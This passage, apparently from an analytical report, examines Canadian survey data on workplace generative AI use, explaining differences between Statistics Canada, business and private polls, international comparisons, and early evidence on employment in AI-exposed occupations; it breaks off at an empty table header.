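The waves were fairly small. Judging by the intervals, each was about as precise as a simple random sample of 2,300 to 3,000 people. The 2.5-point rise between the second and third waves has a margin of error of about 2.2 points, so the true rise could have been anywhere from close to zero to nearly five points. Reported use of natural language processing fell from 11.4% to 10.2% between the same two waves and then rose to 11.9%. These changes are probably noise. The spring 2025 jump in generative AI use is too large to dismiss as noise,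 since its margin of error is about 2.4 points.

Use of natural language processing, voice recognition and machine learning rose by less than two and a half percentage points each over the whole survey, so people were not simply ticking more boxes in later waves.

However, a change in the survey's examples of generative AI might have contributed to the rise. The questionnaire for Statistics Canada's *Canadian Survey on Working Conditions 2024-2025*, whose dates match the first wave, gives ChatGPT, Google Bard and DALL-E, an image generator, as examples. Hahmann and Lovei list the examples as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini. If the agency updated the list between waves, some office workers who were already using Copilot in 2024 may not have recognised it as generative AI until 2025.

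### Has growth slowed?

Past-year use rose by 6.4 points in the little over eight and a half months between the last wave and March 2026. That is about three-quarters of a point a month, roughly half the earlier pace, although it still represents some 1.3 million more users. Taken at face value, the March figure does not support the Business Council of Alberta's view, published in June 2026, that adoption had likely "only accelerated since" mid-2025.

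The right starting point for this comparison is the last wave's 29.5%, not the better-known 22.1%. The 22.1% is an average of all four waves, so it reflects use around February 2025, the midpoint of the survey. HRD presented it as the share of workers who had used generative AI in the year ending in mid-2025. Measuring from 22.1% in mid-2025 gives a rise of 13.8 points by March 2026, or about 1.6 points a month, which would make growth appear to have sped up.

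Allowing for sampling error, use grew by about 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points a month over the four waves and by 0.5 to 1.0 points a month since. Both rates depend on the estimate from the last wave, in summer 2025, so if that estimate was too high, the earlier growth would look too fast and the later growth too slow. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. For growth to have been steady from autumn 2024 to March 2026, the true share in summer 2025 would have had to be about 26%, which is below that wave's interval.

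Differences between the surveys could account for the rest. If past-year use had continued to rise by 1.4 points a month, it would have reached about 42% by March 2026. The Labour Force Survey would then have missed about one user in seven. An error that large is possible given how the agency collected the answers.

### How the two surveys differ

The most important difference is probably who answered. The Working Conditions Survey asks about mental health, harassment and whether the job feels fulfilling, so workers presumably answered it themselves. In March 2026, relatives probably answered for many workers. If they missed as many users as in the earlier example, the true share was about 41%, which would remove nearly all the apparent slowdown.

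The wording also differed, which could have raised or lowered the March figure. The Working Conditions Survey named products, while Statistics Canada's March questionnaire used only the words "Generative AI tools". Someone who knew ChatGPT by name but not the term "generative AI" could have failed to report using it. But respondents in March had just answered two questions about generative AI, one of which described what the tools produce. Those questions could have reminded people that they had used the tools, or led a few to say yes too readily. In the earlier survey, the AI question followed questions about training and had no such introduction.

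The surveys also listed different technologies. The earlier one offered nine, with an instruction to select all that applied, and explained natural language processing with examples such as autocomplete and translation. The March survey offered four and "other", without explanations, and its published questionnaire has no instruction to choose more than one. This made it easier for ChatGPT users to choose only a technology other than generative AI, though such errors could have left at most 5.7% of workers out of the generative AI count.

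The surveys covered almost the same population. Only the Working Conditions Survey left out unpaid workers in family businesses, a group too small to matter much.

The earlier survey may also have missed some people who had only just started work. Statistics Canada used people's previous answers to the Labour Force Survey and asked them to confirm that they had been working in a particular week of August 2024. Someone who found a first job in September would not have qualified. New workers have had little time to use AI on the job, so leaving them out would raise the earlier figures slightly.

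Both surveys let people answer online. Statistics Canada sent participants in the Working Conditions Survey an access code by letter or email and offered help by telephone. The sign-in page for the agency's supplement, *Labour Market Indicators (LMI)*, describes the same procedure. The response method therefore seems a less likely source of problems than who responded.

None of this rules out a real slowdown. Many workers who write or analyse things for a living were already using generative AI by mid-2025, and more than half of those not using it by March 2026 said it did not apply to their job. Growth often slows once the people most likely to adopt a technology have done so. The figures fit this explanation, but they also fit steady growth that the March survey undercounted. The conclusion that use continued to grow is much safer, because relatives' answers, the most worrying difference,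 probably lowered the March figure. The share of businesses reporting AI use also rose, from 12% in the second quarter of 2025 to the 19.2% that Roach reports.

### What a 12-month window does to a trend

Even two identical surveys would give a delayed picture of growth, because both cover the previous 12 months. Suppose none of a firm's 100 employees has ever used generative AI. In January, 24 of them try it. Twelve keep using it every month, and the other 12 stop immediately. In July, 18 people start using it every month, including 12 first-time users and 6 who stopped in January.

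| Month | Used it that month | Used it in the previous 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| January | 24 | 24 |
| February to June | 12 | 24 |
| July to December | 30 | 36 |
| The following January | 30 | 30 |

In February, half the users have stopped, but past-year use stays at 24% because anyone who used the tools in the past year still counts. In July, 18 more people use the tools than in June, but past-year use rises by only 12 points because six of them are returning users who were already counted. Monthly use is now 2.5 times its June level, while past-year use is 1.5 times its June level. The following January, nobody at the firm changes what they do, but past-year use falls by six points because the six people who tried the tools once and never returned are no longer counted.

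Something similar could have affected the Canadian figures. The last wave of the Working Conditions Survey covered use back to the summer of 2024, and the March 2026 question covered use back to the spring of 2025. A worker who tried ChatGPT only once, in November 2024, counted as a user in the earlier survey but not in the later one. If there were many such workers, past-year use grew more slowly as a result, even if the remaining users used the tools more and more.

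Surveys of the general public suggest that frequency of use can rise faster than the number of users. Angus Reid's *Canadians & AI* (2026) finds that the share of Canadians using AI barely moved between October 2025 and February 2026, from 68% to 70%, while more people used it several times a day. In Quebec, Université Laval (2026) reports that more than half of internet users use generative AI, up 19 points from a year earlier, and that the share of those users who use it at least weekly rose from 38% to 54%. If the overall share rose from 32% to 51%, weekly users would have more than doubled, from about 12% to 28% of internet users, while the total number of users grew by about 60%.

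These surveys include use at home and people without jobs, so they cannot show how use at work changed. Still, they are a reason not to assume that growth in the amount of work people do with AI has slowed just because growth in past-year use has.

### Are low-use industries catching up?

Generative AI use has grown proportionally faster in industries where few people used it, but the percentage-point gap between them and other industries has not narrowed. The table compares the industry rates in *Workplace artificial intelligence use* with those for March 2026 in Liang.

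| Industry | Average, 2024–25 | March 2026 | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 52% | 65.6% | 14 | 1.3 |
| Educational services | 42% | 53.0% | 11 | 1.3 |
| Finance, insurance, real estate, rental and leasing | 38% | 59.2% | 21 | 1.6 |
| Agriculture | 6% | 17.5% | 12 | 2.9 |
| Accommodation and food services | 5% | 16.3% | 11 | 3.3 |
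| All workers | 22.1% | 35.9% | 14 | 1.6 |

The rate of generative AI use more than tripled in accommodation and food services and rose by about a quarter in professional services, but the gap between the two industries widened slightly, from 47 to 49 percentage points. Finance overtook education, and its lead over accommodation and food services grew from 33 to 43 points.

The ratio tends to be higher for industries that start from a low rate. Professional services could not have tripled from 52%, because a rate cannot exceed 100%. Odds have no upper limit, and by that measure the low-use industries still grew faster. The odds of use rose about 3.7-fold in accommodation and food services and 1.8-fold in professional services. But percentage points are the relevant measure for an employer or training provider who wants to know how many more people now use the tools. Out of every 100 workers,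 finance gained about 21 users and accommodation and food services about 11.

A small starting figure also makes the ratio sensitive to error. Hahmann and Lovei give intervals for occupations but not for industries. Use among tradespeople and transport and equipment operators rose from 5.1% (interval 4.0% to 6.5%) to 14.7% in March 2026. It therefore grew by a factor of between 2.3 and 3.7, before allowing for error in the March figure. The change of survey could also distort the ratio. If the March questions led 3% of non-users to say yes by mistake, this would add almost three percentage points in accommodation and food services but only about one in professional services.

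The starting figures in the table are averages over the whole Working Conditions Survey, so the gains built up over roughly 13 months, not just since July 2025. Nationally, use in the survey's last wave was 7.4 points above the survey average. If the difference was the same in professional services, use there had already reached about 59% by the last wave, and more than half of the industry's gain came before the summer of 2025.

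Generative AI has spread well beyond the industries that adopted it first. Professional services, education and finance together accounted for 49% of users in 2024–25. If they still employ a quarter of all workers, their share fell to about 42% in March 2026. In the rest of the economy, use rose 13 points, from about 15% of workers to 28%, compared with about 17 points in the three leading industries.

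### The September 2026 survey

No newer figure for Canadian workers seems to have been published by early December 2026, but one should follow. Statistics Canada repeated the AI questions in September with the same wording, so a comparison with March will avoid most of the problems above. By September, the survey's six-month rotation had replaced every household that answered in March. The March results took four months to come out, so the September results would come out in late January 2027 if they take as long.

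If past-year use continued to rise by about three-quarters of a percentage point a month, the September figure will be around 40%. At the earlier pace of 1.4 points a month, it will be between 44% and 45%. The margin of error on the change from March should be about 1.3 points, which is small enough to distinguish the two rates. The September questionnaire also includes a question on how often people currently use the tools, and the answers could show whether regular use is growing faster than past-year use.

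## Why do other surveys give such different figures?

In 2025, Statistics Canada found that 12% of Canadian businesses used AI, while the consulting firm KPMG's *Generative AI Adoption Index* (2025) reported that 93% of organizations used generative AI. Polls of workers differ less, but KPMG reported that half of employees used the tools when the official figure was below a third. Most of these gaps come from differences in what the pollsters asked and whom they reached. The gap between the official spring 2026 figures for businesses (19.2%) and workers (35.9%) also arises because many people use AI at work in ways their employers don't report.

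### What businesses reported in spring 2026

The 19.2% is the share of businesses that had used AI to produce goods or deliver services over the previous 12 months. According to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), the share was 12.2% in spring 2025 and 6.1% in spring 2024. The figures come from the Business Conditions Survey. Between 1 April and 6 May 2026, the agency invited a random sample of 21,105 businesses with employees to complete it online, and 9,251 (44%) did. They reported on almost the same 12 months as the March survey of workers, so timing doesn't explain the gap between the two figures.

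AI here includes more than generative AI. Among the businesses that used it, 36.6% reported data analytics, 34.5% text analytics, 28.2% virtual agents or chatbots and 24.8% large language models. The last figure is less than 5% of all businesses, which is hard to believe when more than a third of workers use generative AI. Some owners who use ChatGPT probably chose "chat bots" or "text analytics" because they did not recognise the term "large language model".

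AI use varied less with business size than one might expect. Of businesses with 100 or more employees, 27.8% used AI, compared with 19.9% of those with one to four. The rate for all businesses was 19.2%, so those with 5 to 99 employees must have averaged slightly less than the smallest ones. Age may partly explain this, because many small businesses are young. The rate was 25.0% among businesses three to ten years old and 15.0% among those over 20.

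Industry mattered much more. The rate was 42.3% in information and cultural industries, 40.4% in finance and insurance and 32.4% in professional, scientific and technical services, but 9.2% in construction and 4.5% in agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting. Industries rank in a similar order for workers, but the business rates are about half the worker rates or less. In professional services, for example, 65.6% of workers used generative AI, twice the share of businesses that used any AI. The gap between businesses and workers therefore exists within industries, so the mix of industries does not explain it.

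Two in five businesses (40.0%) said that AI was not relevant to them. Far fewer cited cybersecurity or privacy concerns (13.4%) or cost (10.6%). Large businesses were the most likely both to use AI and to have cybersecurity or privacy concerns, which 30.0% of them cited, compared with 11.6% of the smallest businesses. Statistics Canada asked what limits AI use, and a company may discover those limits only after it starts using AI.

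These answers have become part of a political argument. The federal government's AI strategy of June 2026 describes low literacy and low trust as the "binding constraints" on using AI more deeply. In *Outdated Data and Dubious Comparisons*, the law professor Geist (2026) replies that most businesses without AI lack a convincing use for it. In an earlier Statistics Canada survey, 78.1% of businesses with no plans to adopt AI said it was not relevant, and only 8.1% cited privacy and security. Geist is right that distrust seems a minor obstacle. But the answers are weaker evidence against low literacy, because owners who know little about AI may call it irrelevant for that reason.

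### Why do fewer businesses than workers use AI?

Statistics Canada counts each business once, whether it has three employees or 3,000. According to Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* (2026), small and medium-sized companies make up 99% of Canadian businesses with employees but close to half of employment. If large companies are more likely to use AI, the companies that use it will account for a larger share of workers than of businesses.

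In an invented economy of 100 firms, 20 large firms have 200 workers each and 80 small firms have five each. Twelve of the large firms and eight of the small ones use AI, and half of the workers at the firms that use AI use it themselves.

| | Firms | Workers | Firms using AI | Workers in those firms | Workers using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 20 | 4,000 | 12 | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| Small | 80 | 400 | 8 | 40 | 20 |
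| All | 100 | 4,400 | 20 (20%) | 2,440 (55%) | 1,220 (28%) |

Only 20% of firms use AI, but they employ 55% of the workers, and 28% of all workers use it. Suppose the other 80 firms all tell Statistics Canada they don't use AI, although one in five of their workers uses ChatGPT for emails. Counting those 392 people raises the share of workers who use AI to about 37%.

The example exaggerates the effect of size. It assumes that 60% of large firms and 10% of small ones use AI, but the actual rates are 27.8% for businesses with at least 100 employees and about 19% for the rest. If those larger businesses have 60% of all employees, only about 24% of employees work for a business that reported using AI. Even if all of them used generative AI, the total would be far below 35.9%. If half of them did, about two-thirds of the country's users would have to work elsewhere. Some are self-employed people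 with no staff, whom the business survey leaves out. The very largest employers may also use AI much more than others with over 100 employees, which would raise the 24% estimate. But it seems likely that millions of users work for businesses that reported not using AI.

Many of those businesses could have answered truthfully. A roofing company whose office manager drafts quotes with ChatGPT is not obviously using AI to produce goods or deliver services. American evidence suggests the wording has a large effect. Until October 2025, the US Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. In November, it began asking about use "in any of its business functions". The rate jumped from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), although businesses had presumably not changed what they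 did.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a review of measures for the Federal Reserve, reports that the increase ranged from 47% in professional services to 159% in manufacturing. This would make sense if wording is the cause, because a law firm sells the documents that AI helps it write, whereas a factory uses AI mainly in the office.

A jump as large as the American one would raise the Canadian rate from 19.2% to about 33%. That estimate is probably too high, because many Canadian respondents seem to have interpreted "produce goods or deliver services" broadly. For example, 19.8% of businesses using AI chose marketing automation from the list of applications.

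A survey by the small-business lobby group CFIB also suggests that wording matters. *AI Adoption and Workforce Training Investment in Canada* (2026) reports that 45% of businesses use generative AI to complete tasks at least once a year. Geist compares this with the 19.2%, but the CFIB ran its survey from April to June 2025, when Statistics Canada's figure was 12.2%, so the gap is even wider than his comparison suggests. Business size doesn't explain the gap, since the CFIB found 39% even among businesses with fewer than five employees. The main reason is probably that "to complete tasks" covers uses like the roofing company's quotes. However, the CFIB surveyed its own members, and those who respond to a survey on digital technology may be more interested in it than other owners.

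KPMG's 93% is the share of 753 business leaders who said their organizations used generative AI "in some form", which would include a trial by one department. Only 31% said they had fully embedded it in their operations. Leaders who answer these surveys also tend to run bigger organizations than the typical Canadian business, which has only a few employees.

### AI use that employers do not know about

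Some employees use AI without their employer's knowledge or permission, a practice often called "shadow AI". This would help explain why so many users work for businesses that report not using AI, but the evidence on its extent is poor.

Canadian HR Reporter gives the most recent Canadian figures, from an April and May 2026 survey by Employment Hero, which sells staff-management software. Of 1,001 Canadian business leaders, 45% suspected that employees were using personal AI accounts at work without the company's knowledge. This doesn't show how many workers do so, because a single employee in a company of 500 would be enough to justify the suspicion. The same survey also questioned 1,500 Canadian workers, and their answers produced the doubtful figure, mentioned earlier, that 34% of workers hide their AI use.

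KPMG found that 42% of Canadian employees were not aware of any employer controls on generative AI. This suggests that many employers pay little attention to how their staff use the tools, though it isn't evidence of unauthorized use, because an employer may have no rules to break. A manager who has never discussed ChatGPT with anyone could easily tell Statistics Canada that the business does not use AI.

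*Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, a report by Kemp for the polling firm Gallup, says that 52% of American employees used AI in their role in the second quarter of 2026, but only 47% said their organization had integrated AI tools. At least about 5% of employees must therefore have used AI without knowing of any such step by their organization. If three-quarters of that 47% used AI, the share would be about 17%, or a third of all users. According to HR Dive, when an earlier round of the poll showed a similar gap, Gallup concluded that some employees were using personal tools or were unaware of their organization's AI strategy. One in five employees did not know whether their organization had integrated AI, and many of them may have been using approved software.

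Allen doubts that shadow AI is still a major reason for the difference between surveys of firms and surveys of workers in the United States. In November 2025, executives reported AI use at firms that employ 78% of the American labour force, so relatively few people could work at firms that are unaware of their workers' AI use. The argument is weaker for generative AI, because firms reporting use of large language models employed 54% of the labour force, not far above the 41% of workers who used generative AI. Allen also acknowledges that executives may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

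Secret use is only part of what goes unreported in Canada. The roofing company's owner may know about the quotes and still answer no. The larger part is probably use that employers know about but don't think of as production, given how much the American rate rose when the Census Bureau changed its question.

### Polls of Canadian workers and adults

Private polls are easier to compare with the 35.9% because they survey individuals. The Environics Institute's *Survey on Employment and Skills* (2025) and KPMG's index cover use at work. The Diversity Institute's *AI and Chat Use* (2026), from Toronto Metropolitan University, and Angus Reid's *Canadians & AI* (2026) cover adults' use for any purpose.

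| Survey | Date | Population | Question | Period | Sampling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour Force Survey | Late March 2026 | Workers aged 15 to 69 | Used generative AI tools in main job or business | Past 12 months | Random sample of households | 35.9% |
| Environics Institute | 12 March to 15 April 2025 | 3,856 employed adults | Used AI programs "to help with tasks at work" | Ever | Online; telephone in the territories | 37% |
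| KPMG | August 2025 | 2,239 employees aged 18 and over | "I use generative AI at work" | None stated | Online research platform | 51% |
| Angus Reid | 11 to 18 February 2026 | 2,020 adults | Used an AI platform that responds to prompts | Past three months | Online | 70% |
| Diversity Institute | 14 to 27 April 2026 | 1,700 adults | Uses AI tools like ChatGPT or Copilot | At least weekly | Online panel | Nearly half |

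The two polls of adults are the least comparable with the official figure. They include students and retired people, and they count personal uses such as asking ChatGPT for a recipe. Personal use is widespread even among workers. When Environics asked the same employed people about both kinds of use, 56% had used AI for their own enjoyment or other personal purposes, compared with 37% for tasks at work. The results of the two polls of adults are also closer to each other than 70% and "nearly half" suggest, because in Angus Reid's poll, too, just under half of respondents used AI daily or weekly.

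Another figure from the Diversity Institute seems to contradict Statistics Canada's. In the institute's poll, 24.8% of AI users said that the tools did most or nearly all of their work, whereas 11.6% of users in the Labour Force Survey used AI for most or almost all of their tasks. A student who has ChatGPT write one whole essay might belong in the 24.8%, but an accountant who has it write one whole letter a week would not belong in the 11.6%, because the letter is a small part of the job.

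Environics's figure is harder to reconcile with the official ones. Environics interviewed people in almost exactly the same weeks as the third wave of the Working Conditions Survey, in which 22.6% of workers had used generative AI. It asked whether people had "ever" used AI programs, so its figure also includes those who had tried them at work before spring 2024 and not since. They would have to make up about 14% of workers to explain the whole difference, which is implausible because only 16.6% of workers had used the tools at all in the year to autumn 2024.

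The surveys differ most on groups that seldom use AI according to Statistics Canada. Environics found that 28% of workers in trades, transport and labouring jobs had used AI at work, while the Working Conditions Survey found 5.1% among tradespeople and transport and equipment operators. Environics reports 45% for workers aged 18 to 24, while Statistics Canada's figure for those aged 15 to 24 was 10%. For professionals and executives, Environics reports 46%, which is between Statistics Canada's figures for managers (38%) and scientific and technical occupations (49%).

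Online surveys would produce this pattern if they mainly reach people who are at ease with computers. Nearly all engineers are, so it hardly matters which ones respond, but plumbers who fill in online questionnaires may be quite unlike those who don't. Relatives answering for workers probably doesn't explain the pattern, because workers presumably answered the Working Conditions Survey themselves. Environics named specific tools, which could have reminded some people that they had used them, but Statistics Canada also named products in the Working Conditions Survey.

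KPMG's 51% is even further from the official figure, which was 29.5% about a month earlier. The wording of KPMG's question cannot explain the gap, because "I use generative AI at work" describes a current habit and so should exclude some people who tried a tool once in the past 12 months. Leaving out the self-employed does not explain it either, because they used generative AI slightly more than employees did in 2024–25.

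The remaining explanation is the sample. KPMG's *Canadians call for clear AI policies as adoption grows* (2025), the news release on the survey, gives the interview dates as 15 to 29 August 2025 and mentions no adjustment for respondents' education or occupation. If 90% of respondents had jobs with high AI exposure, compared with about 60% of the workforce, about 46% of them would use generative AI at Statistics Canada's March 2026 rates. To reach KPMG's 51%, they would also have had to use it more than other people in similar jobs. KPMG's margin of error, three percentage points either way, doesn't account for such differences between the sample and the workforce.

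(KPMG also publishes an index score of 36.74 for 2025, which looks reassuringly like Statistics Canada's 35.9%. The resemblance means nothing. The score combines how many people use the tools with how often, on a scale where 100 stands for mass adoption.)

The surveys also show different trends. KPMG's figure rose from 22% in 2023 to 46% in 2024 and 51% in 2025, and the firm suggests that adoption among workers may be levelling off. Yet the official share rose by nearly seven points between spring and summer 2025. If KPMG mostly reaches people who take up new technology early, its figure would level off while use among other workers was still rising. Environics found a larger increase from 2024 to 2025. The Environics Institute's *The use of artificial intelligence in the workplace* puts the 2024 share at nearly three in ten employed Canadians, and the 2025 share was 37%.

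Statistics Canada's figures are the best guide to how many workers use generative AI, because the agency chooses people at random rather than relying on those who join survey panels. Its 35.9% estimate may be several points too low if relatives answered for many workers, but the private polls don't make it likely that half of Canadian workers were using the tools in 2025.

### Can Canada be ranked against other countries?

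American workers probably use AI more than Canadian workers, but how much more is uncertain. The closest American survey in time is a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees from 4 to 19 February 2026. Kemp reports in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* that 50% used AI in their role at least a few times a year. Gallup asked about AI in general, so the nearest Canadian equivalent is the 41.6% of workers who had used any AI or automation technology, which is about eight percentage points lower.

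The survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming asks about generative AI specifically. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that use at work rose from 40.7% in November 2025 to 45.2% in May 2026. If the increase was steady, the figure for March would be just under 44%, again about eight points above Canada's.

Differences in method could explain much of both gaps. If relatives' answers lowered the Canadian figure by five points, correcting for this would remove most of the American lead in generative AI use. Using KPMG's 51% for Canada would even put Canadians ahead. Rates by industry are also quite close. Allen gives US rates of 62% in professional services and 21% in accommodation and food services in November 2025, compared with 65.6% and 16.3% in Canada in March 2026.

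Surveys of businesses are worse material for a ranking, because they disagree even within one country. Allen compares these American results from late 2025:

| Who answered | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses (Census Bureau) | Share of businesses using AI | 18% |
| Workers (Bick, Blandin and Deming) | Share of workers using generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Executives (Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta) | Share of the labour force at firms using large language models | 54% |
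| Executives (Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta) | Share of the labour force at firms using any AI | 78% |

Allen thinks that firm size is the main reason for the differences. The Atlanta survey includes many more large firms and gives them more weight, because it is designed to represent employment. But even when each firm counts equally, 69.4% use AI. About 38% of the firms have fewer than 50 employees. If 80% of the larger firms used AI, more than half of these small firms must have used it too. The Census Bureau found a much lower rate in a sample made up almost entirely of small firms. The wording may therefore matter more than Allen suggests. The Atlanta survey lists seven technologies, including text generation, so executives might recall uses that they would miss if asked about AI in general.

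The latest Census Bureau figures, from December 2025 to May 2026, range from 17% to 20%, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Canada's 19.2% falls within that range, but the American question covers any business function over two weeks, while the Canadian one covers production over 12 months. The shorter period lowers the American rate and the broader question raises it, so the match could be a coincidence.

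Comparisons with Europe have similar problems. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 19.95% of enterprises used AI in 2025, and the average for OECD countries with data was 20.2%. Geist concludes that Canada, at 19.2%, is roughly in line with its peers. But the Canadian figure is for 2026, while the others are for 2025, when Canada's was 12.2%. On the other hand, Eurostat's survey should produce higher rates than the Canadian question because it lists eight AI technologies and asks about their use for any business purpose.

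The government's strategy makes a less careful comparison, contrasting 8% of small and medium-sized businesses in Canada with 29% to 42% in the Nordic countries, 26% in Germany and 18% in France. Geist objects that the European figures include large firms and leave out those with fewer than ten employees. Including large firms does favour Europe. Leaving out the smallest probably matters little, because Canadian businesses with one to four employees use AI slightly more than the average business. The St. Louis Fed also found that excluding firms with fewer than ten employees does not greatly change the American rate.

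The European ratio between the two kinds of figure does not reliably convert one into the other elsewhere. Across European countries, the share of firms that use AI for any purpose is on average five times the share that use it in production. The St. Louis Fed applied this ratio to the American rate of 7% in early 2025 and got 34%, twice what the Census Bureau found when it broadened its question late that year. Applying it to Canada's 19.2% gives 96%, which is absurd. European respondents evidently understand "production" much more narrowly than Canadian ones do.

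A fair ranking requires the same questions and similar samples in every country. *Firm data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) comes close, with parallel surveys of senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The surveys did not include Canada, so they can't show where it ranks among those countries. The available figures contradict the idea that Canadian workplaces have barely started using AI, but they don't support any particular rank.

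### TechStat, the new programme for measuring AI

Statistics Canada is replacing its patchwork of AI questions with TechStat, a programme it launched at the end of 2025. The government is funding TechStat by redirecting $25 million within the agency, according to The Dais' *Reflections on Canada's 2025 federal budget*. The Labour Force Survey questions on AI are part of TechStat, and the March 2026 figures were among its first results.

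*TechStat*, Statistics Canada's description of the programme, lists five areas: businesses, the general public, workers, the federal government, and the effects of AI on the economy. For workers, the agency plans to measure which tasks people use AI for and what helps or hinders them. It intends to combine surveys with administrative records and publish further data once or twice a year. Linking workers' answers to their employers' would be especially useful, because it could show how many people use AI in businesses that report no use. The agency has not announced plans to do this.

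New business statistics, due from 2027, will cover how common AI technologies are and their benefits and challenges. Statistics Canada has put the Business Conditions Survey on its list of discontinued programs. Geist points out that the government's target of raising business use of AI from 12% to 60% is therefore based on a survey that will no longer exist.

The change could also make later figures hard to compare with the series that runs from 6.1% to 19.2%. If TechStat covers businesses' use of AI for any purpose, the Canadian rate may jump in 2027 as the American rate did in November 2025, and some of the progress towards 60% would come from the new question. Statistics Canada could measure that effect by asking part of the new sample the old question.

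## Does wider use show up in employment?

The March 2026 questions measured how workers use generative AI, not its effects on jobs, pay or output, so evidence of those effects has to come from other data. So far, Canadian employment has not fallen in the broad group of occupations that AI seems most likely to replace. There are signs that people from exposed occupations, and young people in general, find it harder to get hired, but the Canadian studies do not establish that AI is the cause.

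National totals can't settle whether wider AI use has affected employment. Statistics Canada's *Labour Force Survey, November 2026* (2026) puts employment at 21,124,000, about 73,000 more than in March, and the unemployment rate at 6.4%. If AI had eliminated 100,000 jobs over those eight months while the rest of the economy added 173,000, total employment would be the same.

### Employment in exposed occupations

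In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Statistics Canada economists Mehdi and Frenette (2026) compared occupations instead. They used the Labour Force Survey to count employees in the ten provinces from January 2015 to December 2025. They divided these employees into the three exposure groups described earlier and measured each group's growth from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

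Employment grew at similar rates in all three groups. In jobs with high exposure and low complementarity, it rose about 10% for men and about 5% for women between November 2022 and December 2025. Neither increase differed significantly from growth in the other two groups. Job vacancies in the high-exposure, low-complementarity group fell up to the third quarter of 2025, but at about the same rate as vacancies in low-exposure jobs.

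The study's monthly figures show that employment in the high-exposure, low-complementarity group grew by about 3.1% a year for men and 1.6% for women between January 2015 and ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It has grown at almost the same rates since. Low-exposure jobs had grown by less than 0.5% a year before the release, but then began to grow about as fast as the others.

Employment in jobs more exposed to AI no longer grows faster than in less exposed jobs, as it once did, but AI may not be the reason. The earlier period includes the pandemic, which hit restaurants and hotels hard, and the later one includes a surge in immigration. Many of the newcomers were international students, who probably took service jobs. Both events would make employment in low-exposure jobs grow faster after 2022, even without AI.

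The survey could also have missed a small effect. If AI had eliminated 2% of the jobs in the high-exposure, low-complementarity group (more than 100,000 jobs), men's employment there would have grown by about 12% without AI instead of the actual 10%, a difference the survey could hardly have detected.

Employment growth differed more by age than by exposure to AI. Employment rose by about 5% among employees aged 15 to 29 and by 10% among those aged 30 to 49. The populations of these age groups grew by 9% and 11% over roughly the same years, so the number of employees per person fell by almost 4% in the younger group and about 1% in the older one. However, Mehdi and Frenette found no significant difference in young people's job growth between exposed and less exposed occupations.

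Employment growth also differed by education. Employment grew by 10% to 20% in every exposure group among employees with at least a bachelor's degree, but grew little or not at all among those with a high school diploma or less. Graduates use generative AI the most, so one would expect the opposite pattern if the tools were already replacing their users in large numbers. The gap is partly due to clerical jobs, which employ many less educated people and have been declining for years, while digital technology jobs have been growing.

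Programmers are the main exception. Employment in coding-intensive occupations, such as software engineering and web design, grew about as fast as in other jobs, but the gains went mostly to people aged 30 to 49, while the number of coders under 30 stagnated.

### Why Mehdi and Frenette do not blame AI

Employment among young coders could have stagnated because AI was doing the simple programming that firms used to give to beginners, or because a hiring boom had ended. Job vacancies surged in late 2021 and kept rising into 2022 as the economy recovered from the pandemic, then fell. A comparison that starts in November 2022 therefore starts soon after an unusually good period for jobseekers. Firms that had hired too many junior programmers would have cut back even without ChatGPT.

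Trade tensions with the United States from early 2025 gave employers another reason to hold back. Some of the trends also began before ChatGPT, and earlier forms of machine learning may already have been changing jobs. Mehdi and Frenette add that new technologies usually spread gradually, so three years may be too short to detect large effects.

The comparison group, jobs with low exposure to AI, faces a relatively high risk from other kinds of automation. If self-checkouts replaced cashiers while chatbots replaced office clerks, both groups would shrink, and comparing them could miss the jobs lost to AI.

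Exposure also differs from use. In March 2026, fewer than half of workers in the high-exposure, low-complementarity group used AI (45.9%), compared with 14.2% in the low-exposure group. If employers needed 5% fewer of the workers who use AI, employment in the exposed group would fall by only 0.05 × (45.9 − 14.2), or about 1.6 percentage points, relative to the low-exposure group. The gap would have been smaller in 2023 and 2024, when fewer people used the tools.

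### Quebec's vulnerable occupations

A different grouping of occupations gives a much gloomier result. The Institut du Québec's *L'IA dans la pièce* (2026) follows occupations that the institute classified as vulnerable in January 2025. They cover 810,000 workers, or 18% of Quebec's labour force. The institute based the classification on how far digital technology could automate an occupation and how hard it would be for workers who lost such a job to move into another. In July 2026, employment was 5% lower than in 2019 in the vulnerable occupations and 10% higher in the others.

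The two trends diverged from the end of 2022, which fits the release of ChatGPT. However, the institute describes employment in vulnerable occupations as stagnant since then, so much of the 5% loss must date from before ChatGPT. The gap has widened since mainly because other occupations grew.

The institute does not think AI can be singled out either. Vulnerable occupations generally require less skill, and their workers tend to suffer more in any slowdown. These occupations lost far more jobs in the pandemic, before ChatGPT was released. Rising interest rates hurt the labour market in late 2022, and trade tensions have slowed hiring more recently. Most job growth since 2019 has also been in education, health and public administration, whereas vulnerable occupations are mostly in the private sector.

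Breaking the figures down by field helps somewhat. In sales and services, manufacturing and natural resources, employment fell as much in the other occupations as in the vulnerable ones, so a weak economy is the more likely cause. In business, finance and administration, in the sciences, and in trades and transport, employment fell only in the vulnerable occupations, which a slowdown across the whole field can't explain. AI is a plausible cause in offices, where many people use it, but much less so in trades and transport, where few do. The second half of the institute's definition also complicates the comparison, because it selects people who would have trouble finding other work whatever the technology.

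### Fewer hires, not more layoffs

Total employment responds slowly, so AI could affect who gets hired well before it reduces the number of jobs. The Bank of Canada looked for this effect on hiring in individual records from the Labour Force Survey. It scored each occupation from 0 to 1 on how much today's AI could affect its tasks, then estimated how outcomes differ between jobs that score 1 and jobs that score 0.

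| Gap between full and zero exposure, in percentage points | 2015–19 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
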